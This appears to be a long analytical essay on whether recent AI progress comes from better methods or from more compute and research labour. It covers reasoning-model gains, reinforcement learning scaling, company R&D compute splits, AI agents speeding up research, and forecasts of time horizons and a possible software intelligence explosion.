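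As with Scher's catch-up estimate, counting only the student model's training compute is reasonable for predicting how quickly capabilities spread, but not for measuring progress at the frontier. A company whose largest training run used 10²⁵ FLOP cannot use distillation to get a better model than that run produced.

The same problem affected Nvidia's Minitron and Microsoft's Phi in the "secret sauce" study, and it may affect frontier models too. Epoch AI thinks there is some chance that OpenAI distilled its reasoning model o3 partly from GPT-4.5. If so, o3's own training compute would understate the total compute needed to build it.

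### What reasoning was worth

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. It learns to do this through the kind of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used for R1. OpenAI introduced the first well-known reasoning model, o1, in 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best models gained about 8 points a year on Epoch's capability index before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. The acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, but the timing alone does not prove that they caused it.

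Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), by Anson Ho and Arden Berg, estimates the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning training, which is how many times more training compute a model would need to improve as much without it. Ho and Berg fitted a curve relating training compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's GPT models, and used it to compare o1 with GPT-4o, its probable starting point. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the estimated gain was about 9 times. Across several tests and pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning training probably took less than 20% more compute.

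This is a large gain from one change, possibly larger than the gain from the transformer on these benchmarks. However, about a tenth of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement, and the gains seem largest where software can check the answer, as in mathematics. Outsiders measuring the gain also have to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model started from.

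The 10-fold saving in training compute from reasoning came with a higher running cost. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 10 to 20 times as many tokens when it used extended thinking. The alternative, a model trained with 10 times the compute, would have about 3.2 times as many parameters under Chinchilla's rule and so cost about 3.2 times as much per token. Each answer from the reasoning model would therefore cost roughly three to six times as much as one from the larger model.

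Ho and Berg compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking, to separate the effect of training from that of longer answers. They attributed roughly half of the improvement to each. But even without extended thinking, the newer model wrote two to three times as much as the older one. The philosopher Toby Ord corrected for this in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) by comparing the two models at equal answer lengths.

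| Benchmark | Gain from training, at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Ord concludes that most of the gain came from using more compute to answer. But the split again depends on which factor is counted first, because reinforcement learning taught the model to make good use of long answers. In the extreme case where the older model would have gained nothing from longer answers, there would have been no improvement without the training, and the Shapley rule would give training between 54% and 69% of the credit. It is unknown how well the older model would have done with 30 times as many tokens.

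### Scaling reinforcement learning

Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) estimates how much more reinforcement learning improves a model, using a chart that OpenAI published with o1. On a mathematics test, using 100 times as much compute for answering questions raised the score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. A later chart for o3 fits this estimate.

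The early increases in reinforcement learning added little to total training compute because they started from almost nothing. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total by about 9%. Once it uses as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thinks xAI's Grok 4 had reached this point by July 2025. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* similarly expected growth to slow from tenfold jumps to about fourfold a year once it reached the limit of total training compute.

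OpenAI used about ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1, but total training compute hardly increased. A statistical study that measures total training compute would therefore count the resulting improvement as software progress.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objected that Ord's estimate depends on a few points from charts with unnumbered horizontal axes, and that methods have probably improved since o1. If a better method doubled the slope, the same gain would take 100 times as much compute instead of 10,000 times.

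The best public evidence on such methods is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Meta that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. The team fitted S-shaped curves to the share of mathematics problems that a model solved:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the share solved at the start, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and A is the ceiling the model would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

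Different methods had different score ceilings, and some that looked better with little compute fell behind with more. One of the largest improvements came from fixing a mismatch between the software that generated answers and the software that trained the model, which calculated slightly different probabilities. Using more precise numbers in the final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Most people would call this debugging. No amount of compute would take the unrepaired method to a score between the two ceilings, so the fix's compute-equivalent gain is infinite for those scores. Compute-equivalent gain is the standard unit of software progress, but it can't show the size of improvements like this one.

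Khatri and colleagues combined existing techniques into a recipe called ScaleRL and trained one model for 100,000 GPU-hours. Its results closely followed a curve fitted to the first half of the run. When they removed components one at a time, most variants reached a similar performance ceiling and differed mainly in efficiency. In the complete recipe, even the numerical repair made little difference for a model of the same size, although it helped a larger one. The larger model surpassed the smaller one's final score with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, so the scale of pretraining still mattered a great deal.

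Work from 2026 supports the view that pretraining and reinforcement learning are complements. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then rewarded them for solving puzzles. They tried 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning and fitted this law:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log C − log C_ref)

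R is the share of puzzles solved, L is the loss after pretraining, and C is the compute for reinforcement learning, relative to a fixed reference C_ref. The slope g rises with the number of pretraining tokens T and, more weakly, with the number of parameters N. Better pretraining therefore raised both the final score and the return on each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. As total compute grew, the best share of it to use for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% to 28%. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a billion-parameter language model they trained on mathematics, but these models are far from the frontier.

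The supply of problems can also set a limit. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used about 120,000 GPU-hours to study how to divide compute between more attempts at each problem, more problems at a time and more rounds of training. The best number of attempts per problem rose with the compute budget, but only up to a point. On the easier problems it levelled off at 512, although they tested up to 2,048. They argue that such a limit is expected when the starting model and the set of problems stay the same. Further gains would then require a better model or new problems.

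It is unclear whether reinforcement learning follows general scaling laws. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, a Google DeepMind study, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) predicted results in two video games at up to 100 times the compute of the runs used to fit the predictions. The raw scores did not rise smoothly, so the researchers replaced them with ratings from simulated matches between agents. In one game, the best model size did not grow steadily with compute. Zheng and colleagues doubt that every task has a scaling law.

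### Compute spent on answers

Compute for answering questions is a form of scale, since a company can buy more of it once a model can use it. It can partly replace training compute. Ord cites estimates that using about 1,000 times as much compute per answer has the same effect as using 100 times as much for training. But a company pays for training once and for answers every time somebody asks a question. Studies that measure only training compute leave out this kind of scale and attribute its effects to software.

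However, the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls quickly. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, though its higher price per token meant that the cost fell only roughly threefold. Epoch AI estimates that such costs generally fall very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year, and attributes this to distillation, shorter chains of thought, more efficient software and cheaper hardware. A result that depends on scale when a model first achieves it may therefore depend on better methods a year later.

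### The missing breakdown of post-training

No public study divides the gains from post-training among methods, data and compute, as the pretraining studies do. Epoch AI lists only three estimates of these gains: Ho and Berg's, one by Davidson and colleagues of 5- to 30-fold for individual techniques, and an informal figure of 3-fold a year from Anthropic, which gave no reasoning for it. Outsiders cannot calculate a residual either, because companies rarely disclose how much compute they use.

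Experiments on reinforcement learning face other difficulties. Forethought notes that it comes after many other stages of training, each of which could affect the result. It also works only if the model already succeeds some of the time, so tests on very small models may be a poor guide to large ones. And its main benefit may be better performance on tasks unlike those in training, which researchers have no agreed way to measure.

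A grid like Patel and Han's would still be possible. Three starting models, three methods and three sets of problems make 27 combinations, and experimenters could vary the compute and answer length within each run. Khatri and colleagues' longer ablations took 16,000 GPU-hours each. At that rate, the grid would take about 430,000, slightly more than their whole study. Most universities could not afford that, but a large AI company could.

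## Evidence from inside AI companies: spending, staff and testimony

AI companies know what they spend on chips and staff, and can see what happens when they add more of either. Outsiders have to rely on financial documents, company reports and remarks by employees.

Total spending is a poor guide to what a company lacks. A company that divides its research budget well gets as much progress from the last dollar it spends on compute as from the last dollar it spends on researchers. Cunningham and colleagues show that each input's share of spending then equals its elasticity, the percentage gain in research effort from 1% more of that input. If compute took two thirds of the budget, 1% more compute would add about 0.67% to research effort and 1% more staff about 0.33%, but an extra dollar would add the same amount whether it went to compute or staff. The shares also reflect only what managers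 believe about the value of each input, and they are misleading if a company can't buy as many chips or hire as many good researchers as it wants.

OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Much of a budget like this goes to answering customers' questions, so it is weak evidence about research. How a company divides its research compute is better evidence.

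### How companies divide their research compute

Experimental compute is the computing power used for research runs rather than for the final training of a released model. Epoch AI estimated how much OpenAI used in 2024. According to press reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute that year and recorded $1 billion for research compute, a cost it spread over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts actual research spending at $2 billion and the total at $5 billion. It estimated that the final training runs of the models OpenAI released over about a year cost roughly $500 million, or 10% of the total, which leaves 90% for everything else.

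Most of the $500 million was for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated that this run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The midpoints of these ranges give about $480 million. The upper ends give $1.2 billion, which is still only 24% of the $5 billion. The 10% figure is therefore uncertain, but final runs were almost certainly a minority of the spending. The overall totals are less certain because they come from investor documents that included projections for the last quarter of the year.

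*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) made the same calculation for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reported figures for Olmo 3, a family of open models from Ai2.

| Developer | Period | Research and development compute | Share used in final runs |
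|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| Ai2 (Olmo 3) | Whole project | 8.3 million GPU-hours | 17.8% |

The Olmo 3 figure is the most reliable, because two of the three researchers work at Ai2 and could use its records. Experiments, failed runs and ablations took 68.5% of the compute for pretraining, over 91% for each stage of post-training, and 97.5% for the stage of choosing the data mixture. In an earlier Ai2 project that consisted mainly of pretraining, the overall share was about 50%. Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise to the number of stages, since each one needs its own experiments.

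For the three companies, "everything else" is a residual, so besides experiments it includes generating synthetic training data and training models that were never released. It also measures spending rather than computing operations. Chips sit idle more often during research, when jobs fail or need debugging, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of the FLOP than of the spending.

Even so, these figures make it hard to separate ideas from scale. The statistical studies of published models count only the compute used to train each model. If OpenAI doubles its experimental compute and finds a better method as a result, those studies count the improvement as software progress, even though it came partly from more compute. Some of the progress they attribute to methods is therefore a return on scale.

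However, experiments produce knowledge, and a rival can use it without repeating the failures that came before. Denain and Wu therefore expected companies behind the frontier to put a larger share of their compute into final runs. MiniMax fits this expectation, and Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's model Claude to train on. But Z.ai does not fit, and MiniMax's final-run share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, and would be about 12% without it. Three companies are too few to show how much experimentation a follower can skip.

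### Can researchers replace compute?

Good researchers can save compute by choosing experiments carefully and learning more from small ones. If they can do this without limit, hiring more of them speeds up progress even when the number of chips is fixed. But if every promising idea eventually needs a large run, new researchers will end up waiting for chips.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure which is closer to the truth. They used a standard production function from economics:

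F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research effort, K is research compute, L is research labour, and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed amount of compute limits research effort however much labour is added. If σ equals 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

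The table shows how research effort changes as labour grows from 1 while compute stays at 1, using an illustrative value of γ = 0.5.

| σ | Labour × 2 | Labour × 3 | Labour × 12 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 3.5 | No ceiling |
| 2.58 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 5.3 | No ceiling |

For small increases in labour, it hardly matters whether σ is 0.5 or 2.58. For large ones it matters a great deal.

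Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how companies responded to prices. A company that keeps its costs down will use more compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of compute, and σ measures how strongly it responds:

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

Here w is the wage and r the price of compute. If w/r doubles and the company uses four times as much compute per employee, σ is 2. The data had 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and covered OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The estimate of σ was 2.58, so compute and labour looked like strong substitutes.

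This treats an operation in 2014 and an operation in 2024 as equally useful for research. But an experiment that could guide the design of GPT-2 may reveal little about a model thousands of times larger. Whitfill and Wu therefore fitted an alternative version, which replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford:

E = x × (research compute)/(training compute)

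If a company can learn what it needs from runs a thousandth the size of its largest, x is 1,000. In this version, the price of a useful experiment rose over the decade because frontier models grew faster than compute got cheaper. The estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean the inputs are perfect complements.

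The two versions lead to opposite conclusions from the same data, and both have problems. If raw compute were the right measure, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate fell from 2.58 to about zero. One alternative method of calculating compute prices also lowered the raw-compute estimate to 0.89, just within the range that indicates complements.

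The version with near-frontier experiments has a deeper problem, because it assumes that the number of these experiments is constant. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company in every year, the ratio that *The Information* had reported for OpenAI in 2024. Yet headcounts at OpenAI and Anthropic doubled or tripled each year from 2022 to 2024. If researchers and experiments were perfect complements, a sensible company would not have hired so many people without running more experiments, unless most of the new staff worked on products.

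The ratio of one third also looks wrong. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research and development as on final runs. An error that stayed the same over time would change only the constant in the equation, not σ. But the ratio probably did change, since at Ai2 it rose from about 1 to 4.6 between the two projects.

Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that a company could run a trial in which it randomly assigns its teams different amounts of labour and experimental compute, and could make the trial cheaper by using AI agents in place of people. No company appears to have published such a trial. Theory can't settle the question either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, notes that experimental compute could be a strong complement to research labour, but leaves it out of its model.

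### AI agents as extra research labour

The closest available substitute for a randomised trial is the spread of AI agents, programs that write code and run experiments with little supervision. They have added a great deal of research labour within months. The substitute is only a partial one, because the companies were also buying more chips and did not assign the agents at random.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work in the company's research organisation. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. The median researcher used over $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth used over $7,000.

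A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed in November and examined where the agents' performance remained uneven. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), it found that agents independently completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Agents have therefore made some kinds of engineering labour abundant, while others remain scarce. In August, high-level planning was still a minimal part of what they produced.

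More code does not necessarily mean more experiments. In August, OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since January 2025, but the company's compute had also grown. According to one reading of the charts, in a post on the forum LessWrong (Grendel1209, 2026, *Grendel1209's Shortform*), researchers' use of AI rose about tenfold from July to November and the amount of code also rose sharply, but experiments per researcher almost levelled off.

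This is what one would expect if chips limited the number of experiments. But a count of experiments can't rule out that each one had become larger, or that people could not decide any faster which ones were worth running.

An interruption at OpenAI is better evidence of the demand for compute. In August the company restricted its strongest model, Astra, to more secure research environments. In the following week the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers quickly moved work on other models onto the chips, which offset about 85% of the fall. They evidently had more experiments in mind than chips to run them on. But the new work had been a lower priority, so it may have been worth much less than the work it replaced.

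Companies that use AI agents must also choose between labour and experiments, because both now run on the same chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, a figure that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A company would be unlikely to make this change unless it thought some chips were more useful for running coding agents than for running experiments. This suggests that labour was a real constraint at the start of 2026. However, OpenAI did not report the share itself, which could still be small if it started very small.

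### From output per person to better models

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, also reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and that Claude wrote over 80% of the merged code. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI, and Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

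None of these numbers measures how fast the models improve. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied this in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, its staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace.

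Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance.

If that is right, extra research labour can speed up progress without a matching jump in training compute, which is evidence that labour and compute are not perfect complements. The size of the effect is less certain. *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (O'Shei, 2026) contrasts the doubling with informal reports by Anthropic staff that internal tools had made them 12 times as productive. O'Shei argues that faster programming only shifts the bottleneck to hardware, because researchers still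 need time on a cluster to test their code.

The production function shows how much this argument depends on the staff's own estimates. The calculations below assume that the pace of progress is proportional to research effort, that the weights are equal as in the table, and that agents caused the whole doubling. If labour grew 12-fold, σ is a little over 0.5 and compute was a serious constraint. If it grew fourfold, σ is exactly 1. If it only tripled, the doubling is close to what σ = 2.58 predicts, and compute constrained researchers very little. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and the difference between 3 and 12 is well within the range of plausible error.

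METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR also saw no strong diminishing returns. This fits a weaker form of O'Shei's argument, in which a shortage of compute reduces the benefit of each extra agent but does not stop the total benefit from rising. Grendel1209 doubts the doubling itself, arguing that OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so OpenAI's data should have shown a similar acceleration. The levelling-off in experiments suggests that no such acceleration occurred, although experiments are an input to progress and METR measured the models.

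### What researchers say, and what they have to gain

Researchers' testimony is most relevant to x, which represents how far a company can extrapolate from small experiments in Whitfill and Wu's formula. Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many methods work at small scale but fail at large scale. If such failures are common, x is small and cheap labour does not help much.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a project in which the company's agents worked on a safety problem, how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable result. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, with about $18,000 of compute. But the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so although the agents had made small-scale research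 very cheap, testing at large scale was still necessary. This is a single project, so it can't show how often small-scale results fail to transfer cleanly.

Anthropic generally views progress at large scale as "mostly a function of tools and resources". By its account, ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and in between researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. One employee said that "humans have ideas" and models implement and test them much faster than before. That would make ideas the scarce input once agents take over the rest, much as Sutskever argues. Anthropic also reports that Claude's research judgement is improving. In 129 research sessions that had gone off course, its best model in April 2026 suggested a better next step than the human had taken 64% of the time, up from 51% for its best model the previous November. However, Anthropic chose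 moments at which the human had made a poor choice, which made it easier than usual for the model to do better, and another copy of Claude judged the results.

Cunningham and colleagues propose surveying managers about how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice both. No company seems to have published answers. Doubling may also be too small a change to ask about. In the table, doubling labour multiplies research effort by 1.3 if σ is 0.5 and by 1.5 if it is 2.58, and no manager could guess precisely enough to tell these apart. Asking about 12 times as many researchers would separate the two cases much better (1.8 against 5.3), though few managers have any experience of such an increase.

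Most people who could answer this question have a financial interest in the answer. OpenAI and Anthropic sell coding agents, so reports of large productivity gains help them advertise, and both need investors to pay for more chips. Sutskever's company benefits if investors believe that ideas matter more than scale.

Anthropic also had a reason to report a *smaller* acceleration. Its safety policy treats a doubling in the pace of progress as a warning threshold. In the public version of an August report, it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that models from July had plausibly crossed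 the threshold already.

What companies keep secret may be better evidence than what they say. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". Outsiders can't check that reason, and secrecy can also hide embarrassing facts. But if Anthropic meant it, the company believes its knowledge could help rivals advance faster, including some with more chips.

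## What each answer implies for forecasts of AI progress

If every input keeps growing at its present rate, a forecaster can extend the trend in capabilities, whatever caused it. The causes matter once an input starts growing faster or slower. Growth in compute could slow because companies run short of money, electricity or chips, and research labour could grow faster as AI agents take over more of the work.

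### If compute stopped growing

In the earlier example, training compute grows 5-fold a year and methods become 3 times as efficient, so effective compute grows 15-fold. Suppose that training compute then stops growing. What remains depends on how much of the threefold gain came from using existing methods at larger scales:

ln 3 = a + γ × ln 5

Here *a* is the yearly improvement from new methods at fixed compute, and γ measures how strongly the gain from methods depends on compute. When compute stops growing, only *a* remains.

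| Software progress | Growth in effective compute if training compute stops growing | Share of the old pace | Share if compute growth only halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of scale (γ = 0) | 3-fold a year | 41% | 70% |
| Half depends on scale (γ = 0.34) | 1.7-fold a year | 20% | 60% |
| All depends on scale (γ = 0.68) | None | 0% | 50% |

The shares are on a logarithmic scale, so halving the growth of compute means that compute grows 2.2-fold a year instead of 5-fold. If compute stops growing, a gain that used to take one year takes about two and a half years in the first case and five in the second.

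The example assumes that capability depends only on effective compute, that companies do not compensate by using more compute to produce answers, and that researchers keep finding new methods at the same rate. The last assumption is the most doubtful. If the compute available for experiments also stopped growing, researchers might find fewer methods of every kind, although they might also turn to methods that suit a fixed amount of compute.

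### A forecast with slower compute growth

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that progress in methods depends on experimental compute. It forecasts the time horizon, METR's measure of the length of tasks an AI agent can complete. A 50% time horizon of one hour means the agent succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, and OpenAI's research and development compute grew at almost the same rate.

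Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, A is the efficiency of methods, C is training compute and E is experimental compute. The function F converts effective compute into a time horizon. The second equation adapts the economist Charles Jones's 1995 equation for the production of ideas, replacing researchers with experimental compute. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ/A^β. If β is positive, each improvement makes the next percentage gain harder, so keeping A growing at a steady rate requires ever more experimental compute.

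As evidence for this, Cunningham and colleagues cite "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two other economists that covered industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Doubling the density of computer chips, for example, took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

For A to grow at a constant rate, E^λ must grow as fast as A^β, and the growth rate of A then settles at λ/β times that of experimental compute. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so halving compute growth also halves the growth of the time horizon. The last row of the table gives the same result for a different reason, which is that methods need larger training runs to show their full value. In this model, researchers need more experiments to find new methods.

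In this model, software progress would slow but not stop immediately if experimental compute stopped growing. With β equal to 1, progress of threefold per year would slow to about 1.7-fold per year after one year and 1.4-fold per year after two.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share methods but differ in training compute. The time horizon rose with compute roughly as a power law with an exponent of 0.45, so ten times the compute gave a time horizon about 2.8 times as long. The gains levelled off somewhat in the largest models. The test covers only two families, and the researchers inferred Qwen's time horizons from other benchmarks.

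The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections for future compute, in which growth slows from about 2028. A 50% time horizon of one month would then arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Longer and more reliable horizons are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If the levelling-off in the largest models is real, the delays grow further, and the delay for a 50% horizon of one week rises from two years to seven.

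The main model does not include research labour. In a version that includes human researchers, halving the growth of compute reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

### What has happened since

The projected slowdown has not begun, so the delays remain untested. But the time horizon has already grown faster than the trend Whitfill and colleagues used for the case *without* a slowdown. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A working month is about four times as long, or two doublings, so at this rate the one-month horizon would arrive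 around mid-2027.

The shorter doubling time is hard to reconcile with strict proportionality, under which a cut from 7 to 3.6 months would require research compute to grow about 10-fold a year, up from 3.3-fold. OpenAI's total compute budget for 2026 is only about three times its 2025 budget, and falling prices slightly increase the compute that money buys. Either research compute has grown faster than total compute, or something else, such as better methods or AI assistance, has sped up progress.

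The assumption of a constant trend may have been wrong from the start. Faisal puts the earlier doubling time at roughly four months, which suggests that much of the acceleration came before the update.

Measurement error probably does not explain the difference. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling times changed by less than 10%. Individual horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 either way, but at the current rate that shifts a date by only about four months. METR may also have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, an untested bias that could change the doubling time.

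The same proportional increase in the time horizon is also harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This could have exaggerated progress in earlier years, but the best models' horizons are now far above that range. A more serious limitation is that the tasks have checkable answers. Faisal reports that the models still fall short of people on work that requires judgement.

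### Could research speed up without more compute?

Whitfill and colleagues leave out AI research labour, and so exclude a software intelligence explosion. In such an explosion, AI systems automate AI research, the research produces better AI systems, and progress accelerates even though compute stays fixed.

Cunningham and colleagues worked out the condition for such an acceleration. Their model is a loop:

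1. Better methods change how easily researchers find further methods. If methods improve by 1%, the rate of discovery changes by d%. In Jones's equation, d is 1 − β.
2. Better methods also make AI systems more capable, by c% for each 1% improvement.
3. More capable AI systems contribute more to research. Each 1% rise in capability increases the rate of discovery by r%.

Progress accelerates by itself if:

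d + r × c > 1

Suppose d is 0.5, c is 2 and r is 0.3. Then d + cr is 1.1, so a 1% improvement in methods raises the rate of discovery by 1.1%, and the growth rate rises even if staff and compute stay the same. If r is 0.2, the sum is 0.9, and progress continues but gradually slows. So fully automating research is not enough for an explosion if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough.

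To use real data, Cunningham and colleagues rearranged the condition as a product of three terms:

return to research × research effort per unit of capability × capability per unit of efficiency > 1

They measure capability in points on Epoch AI's capability index and estimate the terms as follows:

- **Return to research: 1.** This is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both triple each year.
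- **Capability per unit of efficiency: 6.5.** An improvement equivalent to 2.7 times as much training compute adds about 6.5 points.
- **Research effort per unit of capability: unknown.** The product exceeds 1 only if this term is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

One extra point of capability must therefore raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

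For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues looked at the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. They assumed that AI gave researchers no clear benefit at the start and, based on an estimate by Anthropic's staff, made them four times as productive at the end. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold.

The 9% is an average over more than a year, and the benefit of each extra point has probably been rising. The fourfold figure was self-reported by users of a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. A gain of 15% per point would compound to about ninefold over 16 points. Informal reports of 12-fold gains among Anthropic's staff exceed that, so the conclusion depends on which self-reports one believes.

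Whether progress accelerates also depends on how fast software improves and how much of that improvement depends on scale. The calibration treats better methods as interchangeable with more training compute, but if half the measured gain came from growing compute, the return to research at fixed compute would be half as large. The table shows the productivity gain per point needed for acceleration.

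| Yearly software progress | Independent of scale | Half depends on scale |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 15% | 31% |
| 10-fold | 7% | 15% |

The 10-fold row uses Anson Ho's estimate for Epoch AI, which includes post-training. With that figure and no scale dependence, the estimated 9% would already be enough. With both changes, the threshold returns to 15%. If all software progress depended on scale, no productivity gain would be enough. Research effort may also have grown more than threefold since agents became common, which would lower the return and raise every threshold.

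Ho concluded that scale dependence makes an explosion less likely than he had thought, but does not rule it out. He put the chance of a 100,000-fold software gain within a year at about 15% if AI automates AI research. AI researchers might find methods that bring large gains without more compute, or might make enough progress by building better training environments.

### What a doubled pace implies

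After this calibration, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025. Mowshowitz gives the uncertainty range as about 1.3 to 3 times. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

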